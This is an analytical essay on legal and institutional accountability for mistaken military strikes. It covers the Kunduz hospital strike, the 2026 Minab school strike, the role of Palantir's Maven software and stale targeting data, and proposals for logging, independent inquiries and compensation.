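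Software makes it harder to judge what a person knew. If an officer approves 1,000 strikes knowing that about 5 percent of the targets are wrong, she knows that roughly 50 strikes will hit the wrong target. Yet she can honestly say that each target was probably right, and prosecutors normally have to prove what she knew about a particular attack.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable when they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. It doesn't apply if the analysts and the crew made only honest mistakes, because those aren't crimes and a program can't commit one.

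Military discipline has a lower threshold, since carelessness is enough for dereliction of duty in American military law. But it rarely applies to a vendor's engineers or the civilian officials who set the pace of a war, and it depends on superiors ordering the right kind of inquiry. In IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*, an official explains that Army investigators examined the facts of an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers, not whether anyone had committed misconduct. Finding misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, so the lack of recommended punishments doesn't clear anyone.

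State responsibility avoids the problem of many hands, because a state answers for its armed forces whichever member made the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that a government that violates the law of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and prosecute where appropriate. A victim's family would still have to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake after proper checks usually isn't one. They would also need their own government to take up the case and a court that could hear it.

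After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran could sue the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The United States has since withdrawn from the treaty.

Relatives of the passengers had also sued the American government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. It held that Congress had kept the government immune from claims over wartime combat and that this protected the companies as well. The makers of a kill web's software would probably rely on the same decision. Contractors also have a separate defence if they built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers they knew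 about. A vendor that hid bad test results might lose that defence but still be protected under *Koohi*.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a sixth route, which she calls war torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, lawful or not. The driver's family would only have to show that the state's missile killed him. No state has accepted such a rule.

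### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the US military the hospital's coordinates a few days earlier. The crew meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that Taliban fighters had seized.

In April 2016, U.S. Central Command published its investigation of the American attack on an MSF hospital in Afghanistan. The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing or a list of protected sites, and one of its communication systems failed in flight. After it moved away to avoid a missile, its sensors pointed to an open field when the crew entered the target's coordinates. The crew looked for a building that matched the target's description and settled on the hospital. Just before firing, they sent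 the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it. The aircraft kept firing after MSF phoned to report the attack.

No AI chose the target, and the crew, the soldiers on the ground and the headquarters all made errors. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command and letters of reprimand, but prosecuted none of them. Investigators found that some had broken the law of war, but the military held that this wasn't a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF asked for an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, but the American and Afghan governments didn't give the required consent.

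### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The number of dead is uncertain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A United Nations report used a local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Early in the war, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that no independent source had confirmed the toll.

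KTNV reported that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. A preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that Central Command had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). Israel denied any role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed the target with their military beforehand.

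Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. The school had been part of the base, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's investigation. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the site kept its military label.

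Before the war, analysts updated records of mobile and more dangerous targets first, and didn't get to all the fixed sites. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts asking for old records to be rechecked. Senior commanders set those alerts aside. According to KEYT, two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets. The White House's demand for an overwhelming first day also shortened the time for reviewing targets.

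Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut to one person, did not review the site. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had also decided not to involve the team. Such a review was customary but not required, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error.

#### What role AI played

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. These people expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have worked as designed while its users believed it did more.

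People had classified the site as military years earlier, and there is no public evidence that AI created the false target. The evidence is stronger that software carried the mistake forward. The site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes. Published accounts don't explain how much of the ranking was done by an AI model and how much by ordinary software or people.

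The two news reports differ slightly on whether software failed to warn anyone. According to CNN, warnings about old records appeared and senior commanders overrode them. According to Bloomberg, some personnel relied on Maven to warn them. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, or the people who saw them may not have been the ones who relied on Maven. Publishing the system logs would probably settle this.

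After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reports that targeting experts have also suggested that software could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps. Online maps labelled the school, so such a check would probably have flagged it. The available evidence therefore gives more reason to blame old data, haste and misplaced trust in software than to blame an AI model's judgment.

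#### What the investigations have produced

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the deadly strike on an Iranian school. Central Command chose the investigator, a general from outside the command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Central Command received the general's findings in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) quoted sources saying that only a handful of officers could see the details, though commanders still planning strikes could have learned from them.

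The same sources said the Pentagon hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN the independent investigation was meant to replace it. He attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. His explanation is plausible, since the site changed around 2016, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish some of the findings.

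By October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate defence bills would both force its release. In early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it, whereas Central Command took less than seven months to publish its findings on Kunduz.

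In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". That wording matters because no one was prosecuted over the Kunduz strike, on the ground that the errors were unintentional. If senior commanders knowingly overrode warnings about old data, a prosecutor could argue that they were reckless. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and a conviction would need evidence about what a named person knew.

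Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. In November an Iranian vice-president said Tehran was pursuing legal proceedings over Minab in the United States and four European countries. A claim for damages in an American court would probably face the same obstacle as *Koohi*.

Some of the public blame has fallen on the people closest to the weapon. Amar Ujala's *तुम्हें ढूंढ निकालेंगे* (2026) reports that an Iranian embassy accused two officers of an American warship of ordering the launches, published their names and threatened to find them. If the press accounts are right, the decisive mistakes happened long before anyone aboard a ship received an order, so the officers are in a position much like the one Elish describes. Blame can also fall on the technology. Officials who blame overreliance on AI may be right, but that explanation is also convenient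 for anyone who ignored a warning.

### If the commander always answers

Many officers would reply that no responsibility gap exists because the commander is always accountable, as the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 holds. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, gives a reason by distinguishing what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what she does (deciding and leading). She can therefore delegate some decisions to a program without giving up her accountability.

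This rule gives the victims' families at least one person to hold responsible, but whether it is fair depends on the penalty. Most officers accept that they may lose a command over a subordinate's mistake. Imprisoning an officer for an error she couldn't have discovered would be much harder to defend.

The rule also doesn't specify which commander should answer. The officer who approved the strike on the truck had 40 seconds to decide because her superior wanted hundreds of strikes that day. He may have set that number because a political leader demanded it. Punishing only the officer would make her a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for conditions set by people above her.

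Blaming one person also limits how many wrong strikes the threat of punishment can prevent. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong strikes, more careful review by approving officers would prevent 30, and keeping the database up to date would prevent 60. Threatening to punish only the officers can prevent at most 30. The agency that maintains the database has little reason to improve it if someone else will take the blame.

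The rule works best as a deterrent on senior people. Its defenders can argue that a commander who expects to answer for a strike will demand better data and refuse tools that don't record their sources. A four-star general might well do this, but a captain on a night shift can't reject Maven or make an intelligence agency update its records. The most senior people in the chain of command for the Minab strike had not publicly answered for it by early December, nine months later.

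### Records, owners, inquiries and payments

A useful record would include the data behind each target and how old that data was, the model version and scoring weights, the options the commander saw, the plans the software discarded, every warning, and what each person opened or clicked. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since 1,000 plans a day at 50 megabytes each would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Such records could also protect the weapon crew from blame by showing that they received only coordinates.

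Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the command that made the mistake usually controls the logs. In Minab, it restricted access to the findings. Automatically copying the logs to an inspector outside the command would help. Records also don't prevent mistakes by themselves. In Minab, an analyst had written down the changes at the site, but the note stayed in the wrong system.

Each component could have a named owner who answers for it. The intelligence agency, for example, would name someone responsible for the age of database entries, and the headquarters would do the same for the scoring weights. But the failure in Minab seems to have occurred partly between components. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, while some users thought Maven was checking it. An owner for the database and an owner for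 Maven might each have assumed that the other was looking for stale entries. Somebody should therefore own the check itself and have the authority to keep a target off the list until it is done, because an owner without that authority could be blamed for an error but couldn't prevent it.

Investigators who don't report to the command under investigation would be more credible. The general who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command, but Central Command appointed him and received his findings. The US military has a better model for investigating plane crashes. One board looks for causes and generally keeps witnesses' statements out of disciplinary proceedings, so people are more likely to admit that they ignored a warning. A separate board gathers evidence that lawyers and the public can use. A similar arrangement for strikes would let commanders fix a dangerous database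 in weeks, while decisions about punishment took longer.

Compensation without proof of fault would reach families soonest. The United States has often made condolence payments without admitting liability. After Kunduz, it paid about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. At that rate, the 156 deaths in the UN report on Minab would cost $936,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk. The 1996 airliner settlement used $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Applying the lower rate to the 120 pupils and the higher rate to the 36 others gives $28.8 million before adjusting for inflation.

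Even the larger sum is tiny beside the cost of a war, so it would deter little unless it came out of the responsible command's budget or forced a public explanation. A fixed price could also make civilian deaths look like an ordinary expense if payment replaced discipline and prosecution, but Crootof proposes war torts as an addition to criminal law. If families in an enemy country were paid during a war, their government might take the money. A trust could hold it until the fighting ends, and would still probably be quicker than a lawsuit. The families of the airliner's passengers waited more than seven years for a settlement.
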